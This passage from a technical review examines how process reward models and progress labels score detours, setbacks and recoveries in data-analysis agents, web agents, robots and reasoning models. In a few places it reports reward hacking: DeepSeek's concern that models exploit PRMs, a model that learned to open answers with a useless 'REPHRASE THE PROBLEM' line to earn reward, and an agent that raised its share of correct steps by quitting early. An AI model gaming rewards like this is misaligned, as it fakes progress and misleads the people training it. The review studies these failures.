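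The levels follow only loosely from the formula. For example, saving a finished table makes progress but yields almost no information, so the formula gives it 0.5, whereas the written description of the levels gives it 1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the training labels by following the descriptions, without calculating information gain. In 100 spot checks, 86% of its labels were accurate.

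Two invented runs show when the middle level matters. Run A guesses the wrong column name, then takes four sound steps and gets the right answer. Run B takes five steps without an error message, but the third step silently drops some of the data and the final answer is wrong. Each run's score is the mean of its step scores.

| PRM | Run A (right) | Run B (wrong) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, misses the silent error | 0.8 | 1.0 | B |
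| Three levels, misses the silent error | 0.9 | 1.0 | B |
| Two levels, finds the silent error | 0.8 | 0.8 | Tie |
| Three levels, finds the silent error | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |

Forgiving the failed guess helps here only if the PRM also catches the silent error. Qiu and colleagues removed parts of DataPRM one at a time, and their results are consistent with this, but the effects are small. With 16 attempts, a version that could only reason in text answered 38.89% of the questions. Letting it run code over several turns raised this to 39.77%, and adding the middle level raised it to 40.89%. The last gain is five questions out of 450. The middle level gained two questions with four attempts and eight questions with eight attempts. It helped in all three cases, but it accounts for little of DataPRM's lead over the mathematical PRMs.

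### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

Giving half marks for a correctable failure makes sense when the failed code leaves the data unchanged. But other agents send messages and delete files, and *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that agents often cannot undo such actions.

Their benchmark tests whether a language model can judge the steps such agents take. It contains 1,000 runs on tasks that include web research and customer service, and human experts labelled all 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and helps, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Finding and correcting an earlier error also earns +1. A failed request to a valid web address earns 0, and repeating a failed action without a real change of approach earns −1.

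After a mistake, later steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. An agent that recovers can then earn full marks again, whereas the first-error labelling used in mathematics penalises every step after the first mistake.

Successful runs also included setbacks. Depending on the task set, the experts marked 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in these runs as wrong and another 2.6% to 6.7% as neutral. A scorer that rejected every run containing a mistake would reject many successful ones.

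Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges. The best, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in its thinking mode, agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps and found the exact first mistake, or correctly reported none, in 65.8% of runs. They broke down the errors of two judges by label. Both judges had the most trouble recognising neutral steps and often marked them as positive. Only about one step in twenty was neutral, so a judge could ignore the neutral label and still agree with the experts on up to about 95% of steps. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a judge can recognise exploration.

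The PRMs in the DABStep test penalised exploratory failures too heavily, while these judges tended to score steps that achieved nothing too highly. Fan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to timing, because later events often determine whether such a step was useful. A search result may prove essential four steps later or never matter again. Yet they instruct the judge to use only the information available to the agent at the time. This is fair to the agent, because a sensible search can find nothing, but the judge must then guess how useful the search was.

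The way a program adds up the labels also affects which attempt it chooses. Fan and colleagues used the labels to choose among eight attempts at each question from GAIA, a set of research tasks. One method chose the attempt with the most positive steps, and another the attempt with the highest share of positive steps. Suppose one agent takes three good steps, while another takes the same three but also makes a mistake and corrects it. The second agent has the higher count, four to three, because the correction adds a point and the mistake subtracts nothing, as under gains-only scoring. The first has the higher share, 100% to 80%. With all five judges they tried, choosing by share led to more correct answers than choosing by count.

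An agent can also get a high share of correct steps by giving up. The agent that completed the fewest tasks in the benchmark had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to stop early on hard tasks.

Extending the penalty to dependent steps helped two of the three judges tested. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as the judge, 64.2% of the chosen GAIA answers were right, compared with 50.9% when it judged each step separately. Gemini improved by 5.7 points, but DeepSeek without thinking did 3.7 points worse. These percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the differences would be seven, three and two questions.

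None of the three labels shows whether a mistake can be undone. Sending a confidential file to a stranger earns −1, and so does misreading a search result that the agent could read again. An agent that sent the file might then notice the mistake and earn +1 for apologising. The labels would need to include how serious a failure would be to help decide whether an agent may try something and see what happens.

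### Steps that no checklist item mentions

If an action may be irreversible, it is safest to score it before the agent carries it out. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) do this for agents that use websites in *Web-Shepherd*. They point out that an agent cannot book a plane ticket eight times and then keep the best attempt.

Their PRM, Web-Shepherd, first turns the user's request into a short checklist. For each action the agent proposes, it then labels every item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". With L items on the list, the score is

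r = (1/L) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

where the sum runs over the items and P is the probability that Web-Shepherd assigns to each label. The system averages this over five samples. The agent proposes five actions, and the system carries out the one with the highest score.

Suppose the task is to comment on an article, and the checklist items are to open the article, write the comment and submit it. The agent has opened the article but must log in before it can comment. If Web-Shepherd is certain of each label, the possible scores are as follows.

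| Proposed action | How the PRM labels the three items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Log in, judged to serve no item | Yes, No, No | 0.33 |
| Log in, judged to help with writing the comment | Yes, In Progress, No | 0.50 |
| Type in the comment box | Yes, In Progress, No | 0.50 |
| Type in the comment box, judged to finish the writing | Yes, Yes, No | 0.67 |

Logging in does not lower the score, because the item already finished still counts. It loses because another action appears to make more progress. Logging in can win only if Web-Shepherd scores it as helping with an item on the list, and even then it may only tie. The system breaks ties in favour of the action that the agent proposed more often.

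The hardest tasks in the training data took a median of about 20 steps and had four or five checklist items, so at least 15 of the steps completed no item. The "In Progress" label gives some of these steps partial credit. When Kim and colleagues added the label for an ordinary language model acting as judge, the model picked the expert's action out of five candidates 40.7% of the time, up from 33.5%.

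The instructions count a checklist item as satisfied if the agent completed it earlier in the run, so an agent that undoes finished work does not necessarily lose credit. For example, it can take a shirt of the wrong size back out of the basket. But the checklist may also not reflect a mistake, such as emptying the basket by accident.

In live tests on 165 web tasks, choosing actions by Web-Shepherd's checklist-based score raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o-mini from 23.64% to 34.55%. However, Kim and colleagues found that undervaluing preparatory steps was one of Web-Shepherd's most frequent errors. In one case the save button was further down the page, but Web-Shepherd gave scrolling a low score and the agent clicked on something else.

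They also tried using a fall in the score as a warning. Whenever a proposed action scored lower than the previous one, the agent received Web-Shepherd's written comments and could revise the action up to twice. The success rate rose from 23.64% (39 tasks) to 27.88% (46 tasks). Most of the warnings that changed an outcome must therefore have been helpful, but the test did not measure how often the warnings made the agent drop a useful detour. A step that leaves the score unchanged, such as the login in the first row of the table, would not trigger a warning.

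### Elapsed time as a label

Robot tasks rarely have a checklist that a program can verify, and labelling every frame of a video by hand is slow. Many researchers instead measure progress by the time elapsed in a successful demonstration. If a demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the labels rise from near 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last.

Such labels cannot show a setback. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloth-folding demonstration in which the robot smooths a garment, loses its grip and creases the cloth again. The label rises throughout, by H/T over any H frames, whether the robot is folding, waiting or undoing its work.

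This is worse than a score that misses only some setbacks. The label rises by the same amount at every moment in a demonstration, so an engineer can't use the rise to pick out the most productive moments. The rise, H/T, differs only between demonstrations and is larger when T is smaller, so the engineer ends up picking the fastest demonstrations.

UR-VC, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, corrects the labels by comparing demonstrations with each other:

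1. An image model converts every frame into a list of numbers, so that frames showing similar scenes have similar lists.
2. For each frame, the program finds the most similar frame in every other demonstration, looking only at frames whose time label is within 0.3 of its own.
3. It discards matches that are not similar enough.
4. The new label is the average of the time labels of the remaining matches.

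Suppose the robot has smoothed the cloth by halfway through a demonstration, at 0.50, and the slip leaves it creased at 0.60. Cloth creased in the same way appears at 0.40, 0.42 and 0.47 in three other demonstrations, so the corrected label after the slip is the mean of those three values, 0.43. If the label before the slip stays at about 0.50, the setback is now scored as a loss of 0.07, whereas labels based on elapsed time gave a gain of 0.10.

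The limit of 0.3 prevents absurd matches but also hides large setbacks. If the cloth slid into a heap at 0.60, similar heaps in other demonstrations would mostly appear near the start, say at 0.05, which is too far away for the program to use. The lowest label it can give is 0.30, and if it finds no good match within the limit, it leaves the label at 0.60.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to 150 real demonstrations. For 13.4% of frames, the corrected label fell by more than 0.02 over the next 5% of the demonstration, about 1.7 seconds. Nobody had measured the true progress, so it is unclear how many of these falls were real setbacks rather than the result of imperfect matches. The corrected labels still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, which is expected because no label can move by more than 0.3.

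### What the corrected labels did for a robot

Zhao and colleagues then trained two policies on the same demonstrations, including 1,795 that passed through badly creased states and recovered. For one policy, they marked the 20% of frames with the greatest corrected gain as good examples, and at test time asked it to act as in the marked frames. They trained the other policy without marks. Each policy attempted to flatten and fold a garment 180 times, 30 times on each of six table surfaces.

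The policy with corrected labels succeeded 142 times (78.9%), and the other policy succeeded 131 times (72.8%). The first did better on five of the six surfaces, but eight of its eleven additional successes came on one of them, a light-yellow cloth. If the policies were equally good and the attempts independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

The comparison also leaves out a policy trained with marks based on uncorrected time, which would be the most useful for studying setbacks. Any benefit may come from marking good examples at all, rather than from registering slips. In their survey of progress models for robots, Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that a reward may improve a policy without representing progress faithfully.

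### A task that runs forwards and then backwards

Labelling progress by elapsed time causes a further problem when the same scene occurs twice. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethink Before You Execute*, used such labels to train a small model to estimate a robot's progress. The model worked on ordinary demonstrations of a robot taking out drinks. The researchers then followed each demonstration with a reversed copy, so that the robot completed the task and appeared to undo it, and again labelled the longer video by elapsed time.

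Each scene now appeared twice with different labels. A frame a fifth of the way through, for example, was labelled 0.2 the first time and 0.8 the second. The two labels always add up to 1, so a model given only the current frame could do no better than predicting 0.5 every time. The trained model's estimates had no visible relation to the labels.

Ye and colleagues conclude that elapsed time is a valid progress label only if no two moments of a task look the same. Many household tasks don't meet this condition. For example, a robot that opens a drawer, takes out a spoon and closes the drawer sees the same closed drawer at the end as at the start. UR-VC has the same weakness as elapsed time, because it treats similar-looking frames as showing similar progress.

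Ye and colleagues call the failure structural, which is slightly too strong for their own model. The model also received the step number and its own previous estimate, and could in principle have used them to tell the two halves apart, but it did not learn to do so. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the step number was available, and take the failure as evidence that the model relies on what it sees rather than simply counting steps. Adding memory may therefore not solve the problem unless the training labels also make that memory useful.

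### Other ways to teach a score about setbacks

Making the labels in the mirrored test fall from 1 back to 0 during the reversed half would remove the contradiction. Each scene would then have the same label both times, and the model would have examples of lost progress. An engineer could also repeat a frame several times with an unchanged label to show that waiting earns nothing. But reversed demonstrations don't look like real accidents. A robot that lifts a cup carefully appears, in reverse, to set it down carefully, whereas a slipping cup falls. Reversed video would also teach the model that undoing work is always a loss, which is wrong when a task requires it.

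People can label retries directly, as the experts did for Fan and colleagues, and give credit for the correction itself. This takes a lot of expert time, since two experts had to read every run. It also depends on clear rules, because the two experts agreed on only 89.1% of the labels even though they could consult official solutions and suggestions from three models.

A model can also compare two moments and predict the change between them. Zhang and colleagues describe several robot systems of this type. VLAC predicts whether a pair of observations, one before and one after an action, shows progress or regress, and Robo-Dopamine learns a value for the change from one state to another. These outputs can be negative by design. But measuring progress on the whole task requires adding up the changes, and the errors accumulate. If each estimate is too high by 0.02, the total after 20 steps is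 too high by 0.4. Comparing two nearby moments can also miss a connection to a much earlier event, such as picking up a key.

In a simulator, a program can read the positions of objects directly and use them to calculate setbacks and recoveries without an image model. Zhang and colleagues consider this highly effective when the simulator represents everything that matters, but often unrealistic for real-world robots.

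| Source of the score | What it can register | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Nothing but a steady rise | All setbacks, and scenes that occur twice |
| Matching frames across demonstrations | Small setbacks that other demonstrations also contain | Large setbacks, and different stages that look alike |
| Reversed video with falling labels | Work visibly coming undone | Real accidents look different, and it penalises necessary undoing |
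| Human labels | Exploration and corrections | Expensive, and neutral steps are hard to define |
| Comparing before and after | Gains and losses at each step | Errors add up, and it can miss earlier events |
| Simulator state | Exact changes in the recorded quantities | Rarely available outside simulation |

The studies used different tasks and measures, so they do not establish which of these works best.

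### Accidents and deliberate steps back

Suppose a robot has folded a sleeve crookedly and has to unfold it before it can finish. An image model may barely distinguish the crooked fold from a good one, so a method such as UR-VC might rate the crooked fold at 0.70 and the unfolded cloth at 0.45, a loss of 0.25. The loss would be the same if a good fold slipped open by accident. Zhao and colleagues mark the frames with the greatest gains as good examples, so they would leave out the unfolding in both cases.

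The rating after the step may be right, because the robot faces the same remaining work whether it opened the sleeve deliberately or by accident. The rating before the step is wrong. A crooked fold that the robot has to undo is worth slightly less than flat cloth, since undoing it takes time. An accurate value would therefore rise during the deliberate unfolding and fall during the accident. To tell the two apart, a scorer has to detect flaws in the state before the step, and training it only to detect falling progress does not teach it that.

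None of these studies tested whether a score could distinguish accidental losses of progress from deliberate ones. Qiu and colleagues came closest by examining failed commands in successful runs, but those commands gathered information and did not undo finished work. The robot study by Ye and colleagues used only tasks without repetition.

Because the evidence is still thin, it matters how a system responds when its score drops. In Ye and colleagues' system, the robot plans a batch of movements, and the progress model predicts how far the next few will advance the task. If the predicted rate of progress is high enough, the system continues with the plan. Otherwise, it discards the rest and makes a new one.

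Suppose a task usually lasts 100 steps, and the robot has reached a progress score of 0.40 after 40 steps. It needs to gain the remaining 0.60 in 60 steps, or 0.01 per step. If the next ten movements are a deliberate retreat to 0.35, progress changes by −0.005 per step, which is below the required rate, so the system makes a new plan. But it always carries out the first movements of a new plan without checking them, ten in simulation and four on the real robot. If the new plan starts with the same retreat, the robot can still retreat in short stretches, but it has to plan more often.

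With this rule, the robot successfully packed hand cream, the hardest of three real tasks, in 19 of 30 attempts, up from 15. A false alarm here uses some computing time. In Web-Shepherd's search, a low score for a step makes the agent take a different action, and in training it could lead an agent to avoid the step altogether.

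## Training experiments with language models

Two reports from January 2025 explain why their developers trained reasoning models without scoring individual steps. *Kimi k1.5*, by the Kimi Team, argues that step scores would penalise mistakes that a model goes on to repair. *DeepSeek-R1*, by DeepSeek-AI, objects for reasons unrelated to detours: step scores are hard to define, hard to get right and easy to exploit.

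### Mistakes that the model goes on to repair

The Kimi Team trained its model to write out its reasoning in a long chain of thought before each answer. The basic reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many training systems add a value network, a model that estimates the chance of success from each partial solution, to identify which steps raised or lowered it. The team did not use one, partly to save computation and partly because of a thought experiment.

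Suppose a model has written part of a solution and has two possible next steps, one that leads directly to the right answer and one that contains an error. A perfect value function would give the error a lower value, so training with it would make the error less likely. But the team hypothesises that taking the wrong step is "extremely valuable" for training, because a model that then recovers can learn from trial and error. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a run that recovers and answers correctly earns credit for every step, including the mistake.

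The earlier fence problem shows a difficulty with the argument. Suppose the model writes the right perimeter in half of its runs and always finishes correctly from there. In the other half it writes 23 metres, and it corrects this mistake 40% of the time. Its success rate is therefore 0.7. A standard outcome-based method credits every step in a run with the outcome minus this average, which is +0.3 in a successful run and −0.7 in a failed one.

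| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Credit from a perfect value function | Average credit from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the right perimeter | 1.0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Write the wrong perimeter | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Then correct it | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Then carry on regardless | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

Over many runs, the outcome reward discourages the mistake exactly as much as the perfect value function does. The mistake earns +0.3 in a run that recovers, but the failed runs outweigh this. Both methods also teach the correction, since each gives correcting the mistake a full point more than carrying on. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Rewarding Progress* that standard training already uses the model's own advantages, so adding them again as step rewards doesn't change what the model learns to prefer. The Kimi algorithm differs in some details,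 but its team notes that the update resembles the standard one.

The argument is stronger against a value network that is still learning. If the network has trained on few recoveries, it may estimate the chance of success after the mistake as near 0 instead of 0.4, and training would discourage the mistake too much. The team also hopes that practice at recovering will help on problems outside the training set. Neither a value function fitted to the training problems nor the outcome reward measures that benefit.

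Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on a small set of worked solutions chosen to show planning, checking, reflection and the exploration of alternatives, so the outcome reward alone did not teach it to backtrack.

The team also added a length reward that works against repairs. For several answers to the same problem, it calculates

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

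A correct answer receives λ times a weight, and a wrong answer receives this only if λ is negative. If the shortest answer has 400 tokens, the longest has 1,000, and both are correct, the shortest gets +0.5 and the longest −0.5 before weighting, even if the longest used its extra tokens to find and repair a mistake. The team observed that this reward could slow early training, so they left it out at first. Li and colleagues took a similar precaution with their penalties on robot navigation.

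### DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning PRMs

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) early in the development of R1 but abandoned them, citing three problems. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, using a trained PRM leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to raise its score without reasoning better. Retraining the PRM takes more computing and complicates training.

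DeepSeek found that process reward models (PRMs) were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged their benefits too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that its failed attempts with PRMs do not show that they cannot work.

These objections would apply even if no problem ever required backtracking, and a PRM that needed few resources and was hard to exploit could still penalise every repaired mistake. DeepSeek's argument has since become mixed up with Kimi's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among DeepSeek's reasons that self-correction would not emerge if step rewards "micromanage the reasoning process", which is closer to Kimi's argument. DeepSeek did suspect that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit exploration, but that was its reason for skipping training on written examples before reinforcement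 learning.

DeepSeek skipped those examples when training R1-Zero, which it rewarded only for correct answers and the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to write "wait" much more often while reconsidering its work. A model can therefore learn to backtrack without step rewards, at least if it is capable enough beforehand. DeepSeek's earlier attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and those models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

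The R1-Zero results do not show that step rewards would have prevented backtracking. DeepSeek's account of its PRM trials gives no figures for how often models corrected themselves. In the training experiment by Zhang, Shan and colleagues described earlier, a model wrote more self-checking phrases even though its step reward for a repair was never positive.

### Measuring progress with a different policy

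Setlur and colleagues kept step rewards but changed what the rewards measure. They call the model in training the base policy, π, and use a separate policy, the prover, μ. The prover's advantage, A^μ, is the change in its chance of reaching the right answer if it takes over after a step rather than before it. A step therefore earns credit for making the problem easier for the prover, whether or not the step is mathematically correct.

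The training objective adds these advantages to the outcome reward:

J(π) = expected outcome + α × Σ expected A^μ(s, a)

The sum is over the steps of a solution, and α sets the weight of the step rewards. The actions come from the policy being trained, but the states come from runs by its previous version.

To see how this affects one step, suppose training makes action a slightly more likely in state s. The expected outcome changes in proportion to Q^π(s, a), the base policy's chance of success after that action. The second term changes in proportion to αA^μ(s, a). It includes nothing for later steps, because the objective takes the states as given and ignores how the action changes which states come next. Each step therefore has an effective reward of

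Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a)

If the objective did include those effects, the prover's advantages would telescope over a whole solution, adding up to the outcome minus the prover's chance of success at the start. The full objective would be (1 + α) times the outcome, minus a constant, so it would rank policies exactly as the outcome reward does. Setlur and colleagues relate their reward to the potentials of Ng and colleagues, but Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not cover an update that leaves out the later terms.

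### Provers that are too weak or too strong

A very weak prover's chance of success stays near 0 whatever step comes before, and a very strong prover's stays near 1 even after a useless or mistaken step. Both provers' advantages are therefore near 0, so the effective reward is almost the same as the outcome reward alone.

One way to make a stronger prover is to let the base policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. For example, if the base policy would succeed 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another, the prover would succeed with probabilities 1 − 0.9^K and 1 − 0.7^K.

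| Attempts allowed | Prover's success after the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A prover with four attempts separates the steps best here. In search tests on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model, a prover with four attempts also did better than provers with two or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter version, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using that model as its own prover.

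Setlur and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much one idealised training update improves the base policy. The bound is higher when the prover's advantages vary more across the steps the base policy might take, and lower when they conflict too strongly with the base policy's own advantages. A prover can be weaker than the base policy and still be useful, provided its advantages distinguish between steps and mostly match the base policy's on which steps help.

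A stronger prover reduces the penalty for a mistake that the model later repairs. If the prover can easily recover from a wrong perimeter, writing one barely lowers the prover's chance of success. But the correction also receives almost no credit, since the prover would have succeeded anyway.

### A detour under the effective reward

Suppose the base policy is solving an equation. It could make a substitution that temporarily makes the equation longer, after which it succeeds 30% of the time. Or it could expand the brackets as usual, after which it succeeds 20% of the time. The prover is worse at using the longer equation, so the substitution lowers the prover's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Expanding the brackets leaves it unchanged.

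| Weight α | Substitution | Expanding the brackets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The detour scores higher than the alternative if α is below 1 and lower if it is above 1. In search, Setlur and colleagues set α to 0.5 for their two smaller models and 0.2 for the largest. In training, the best values were 5 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 3 for the 9-billion-parameter one. With those training values, the update would favour expanding the brackets, even though the base policy does better with the substitution.

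Later gains do not cancel this penalty. If the next step simplifies the equation and raises the prover's chance of success by 0.40, that step gets the +0.40, but the substitution that made it possible still gets −0.10. With α = 3, the base policy's success rate after the substitution would have to exceed 50% before the update favoured the substitution. The prover stayed fixed during training, so it would not learn to use the longer equation.

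This problem arises only when the base policy can use a detour better than the prover can. If the prover can also use the detour, its chance of success rises and the detour earns a bonus. The theorem's condition on disagreement is an average over many states, so it can hold even if the prover is wrong about a few important detours.

### Gains in accuracy and training speed

Setlur and colleagues trained models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. Each model had already learned from its own correct solutions. Training with the effective reward then raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. Both finished more than 7 points above versions trained on outcomes alone, and they matched the accuracy of those versions with about a sixth as much training data. Earlier PRMs used in reinforcement learning had added only one or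 two points.

The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, although each soon became better than its prover. The trained models could also solve more of the hard problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. One likely reason is that the effective reward can credit a good step in a failed solution, whereas the outcome reward discourages the whole solution.

Most weights between 0.5 and 6 did better than the outcome reward, so on these problems the benefits outweighed any harm from the prover misjudging useful detours. But the experiment limited each response to 512 tokens, which left little room to try a wrong approach and then abandon it. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens on a set of 2024 competition problems. Results for solutions that backtracked were also not reported separately.

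When the reward was the prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never moved on to a better strategy. A capable prover has a high chance of solving the problem both before and after this useless line, so the line received a positive reward without improving that chance. A reward based on advantages, which measure the change, would have been about zero.

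### Does logging in need a separate progress term?

Xi and colleagues used the change in success for agents as well as for mathematics. They trained their PRM to predict a step's chance of leading to success, and added a term to make changes between neighbouring steps accurate too. With M for the PRM's score and Q̂ for the estimated label, the added term is the average of

[(M of this step − M of the last step) − (Q̂ of this step − Q̂ of the last step)]²

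Their motivating example is a web agent that has to log in before commenting. They argue that a score for future success alone does not properly capture the local progress the agent makes by temporarily leaving the page.

With a sound estimate of future success, logging in already scores higher than skipping the login. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time after opening the login page and 5% of the time after trying to comment without logging in. If it chooses each action half the time, the value of the current state is 0.325. Subtracting that value from each success rate gives advantages of +0.275 and −0.275. The ranking stays the same because the same value is subtracted from both.

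The added term has no effect if the PRM already predicts every label exactly, but it can still help when the PRM makes errors. Suppose the labels for the step before the login and the login itself are 0.40 and 0.50. One PRM predicts 0.50 and 0.60, and another predicts 0.50 and 0.40. Every prediction is wrong by 0.10, so a loss based only on individual scores is the same for both. The progress term is zero for the first PRM, which predicts the right change, and 0.04 for the second, which scores the login lower than the step before it. The term can therefore help a PRM learn about detours that it would otherwise score badly.

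Xi and colleagues tested their PRM on WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products. The table gives success rates for an agent based on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the 4 × 4 setting, for example, the search keeps four partial runs and tries four next actions from each.

| Scorer | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the final outcome | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Predicts each step's value | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
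| AgentPRM | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Without search, the agent succeeded 48.0% of the time after training on its own successful runs. The gap between AgentPRM and the step-value scorer is not due to the progress term alone, because the step-value scorer labelled every step in a run with the run's outcome, while AgentPRM calculated its labels from the outcome and its own predictions for later steps. When Xi and colleagues replaced AgentPRM's labels with hard labels from sampled completions, success in the largest search fell to 70.5%.

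Removing the progress term also lowered performance, but the test did not cover logins or any other detour. WebShop allows only six rounds of interaction to find, customise and buy a product. The WebShop results also come from search, so they do not show what an agent would learn from this reward.

For reinforcement learning, Xi and colleagues used two other tasks, BabyAI and TextCraft. In BabyAI, the agent moves around a grid and may have to unlock doors. In TextCraft, it makes items from ingredients that it may first have to craft. AgentPRM led to steadier learning and better final scores than the other reward models. Both tasks can require the agent to fetch something before it can approach its goal, but the results combine cases that need such detours with cases that don't.

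### Credit for useful steps in failed runs

An outcome reward can penalise a good detour because of a later mistake. For example, a household agent might correctly take an apple to the microwave and heat it, but then put it on the wrong table. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds credit for useful steps in failed runs like this one. Its method, SCPO, builds on GiGPO, a training method that compares both runs of the same task and actions taken from the same state.

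SCPO takes the longest successful run in the group as a reference. A fixed text model compares each step of a failed run with each step of the reference, using descriptions of both the situation and the action. If the similarity M is above a threshold, the failed step can earn

(M − λ) / (1 − λ)

where λ is a constant. With λ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.8 before scaling. The step must also match a later position in the reference than any position already credited. This is similar to a running-record reward, except that it measures progress along a successful run instead of distance to the goal. The method also considers the failed steps out of time order, so that routine early steps do not use up most of the credit.

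The agent with the apple can earn credit for going to the microwave if the successful reference run also went there, even if this takes the agent further from the apple's destination. It earns no more credit for matching the same part of the reference run again, and none for a useful detour that the reference run does not contain.

The credit is never negative, but it can still discourage an unfamiliar detour. Suppose two failed runs reach the same state, where one takes a step that matches the reference and the other tries a different route. GiGPO compares each action with the average of the two, so adding credit to the matching step pushes the other below average. If no run has succeeded, SCPO has no reference and adds no credit, so it cannot help an agent discover a detour that every run has missed.

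Xu and colleagues tested whether the rule against repeated credit mattered, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs for both versions of SCPO. The GiGPO figures come from the GiGPO paper.

| Task | GiGPO | SCPO | SCPO with repeated credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 94.4% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 67.5% | 88.6% | 66.5% |
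| Clean an object, then move it | 94.8% | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Heat an object, then move it | 94.4% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Cool an object, then move it | 79.8% | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Move two objects | 76.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| All tasks | 86.7% | 93.7% | 90.1% |

Removing the rule against repeated credit lowered overall success by 3.6 points. The standard deviations were 4.1 points with the rule and 1.6 without it, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 for the difference, so the result supports the rule only weakly. The comparison also tests a defence against wandering, since without the rule an agent could earn reward by repeating the same useful-looking step.

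The cleaning, heating and cooling tasks come closest to testing detours, because the agent has to take the object to a sink or appliance before putting it in its final place. SCPO scored 13.0 points higher than GiGPO on cooling and 2.1 higher on heating, but 1.4 lower on cleaning. Allowing repeated credit improved results on heating and cleaning but worsened them on cooling. These results do not show a consistent effect on tasks that require a detour.

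The choice of reference run also affects how SCPO treats wandering. Using the shortest successful run as the reference, instead of the longest, reduced overall success from 93.7% to 91.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a longer reference gives failed runs more useful steps to match and preserves exploration. But if a successful run is long because the agent wandered, SCPO can reward other runs for copying the wasted steps.

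### Net progress that training credits one action at a time

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) rewards changes in progress on tasks where an agent inspects images, stores what it finds and uses it later. Each task has a graph of subgoals. A subgoal counts only when the agent has valid evidence for it and has met all its prerequisites. The progress score is roughly the fraction of subgoals that count, with some extra credit during training for searches that find a needed record. The reward for an action is the new score minus the old one, with a deduction if the action is an error.

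If the agent loses a subgoal and later regains it, the changes in reward cancel, apart from any deductions for errors, so the total reward for the run does not penalise a useful detour itself. But the training update assigns credit to an action by comparing immediate rewards among actions taken at similar stages of the task, rather than by using the total. The sign of an action's own reward determines whether training encourages or discourages it.

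Suppose an agent has completed three of five subgoals and must overwrite a stored record to finish the task. The overwrite temporarily cancels one subgoal, so the score falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The next action restores that subgoal and completes another, raising the score to 0.8. The rewards are −0.2 and +0.4, a net gain of 0.2, but training would discourage the overwrite and encourage only the action after it. An action that leaves the score unchanged, such as logging in when the graph has no subgoal for it, gets a weight of zero.

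Designers can avoid this in tasks they understand well by making each preparatory step a subgoal. Chen and colleagues do this for many of the records that an agent must store and retrieve, so the agent can earn credit for saving a word it has read in an image, even though the final question comes several images later.

The researchers also compared ways of rewarding progress, using a 3-billion-parameter model and the same amount of training for each. The model succeeded only if it answered correctly and met every evidence requirement.

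| Training reward | Main test, 500 tasks | New tasks, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Current progress, paid at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |
| No progress reward | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |

Rewarding the current score at every step did worst; it can reward waiting, as it did in the blocks puzzle. On the main test, rewarding changes in the score did 3.2 points better, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6. It beat using no progress reward by only ten tasks out of 500. The model without a progress reward finished fewer whole tasks but completed a larger share of individual subgoals, 54.1% compared with 51.8%.

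A larger model completed 60.0% of 200 tasks with the full method and 48.5% with an outcome reward, but the full method also changed how training assigned credit to actions. When both rewards were used with credit assigned by action, replacing the outcome reward with the graph reward raised success from 53.5% to 60.0%. None of these comparisons separated tasks in which the score had to fall from tasks in which it could rise steadily.

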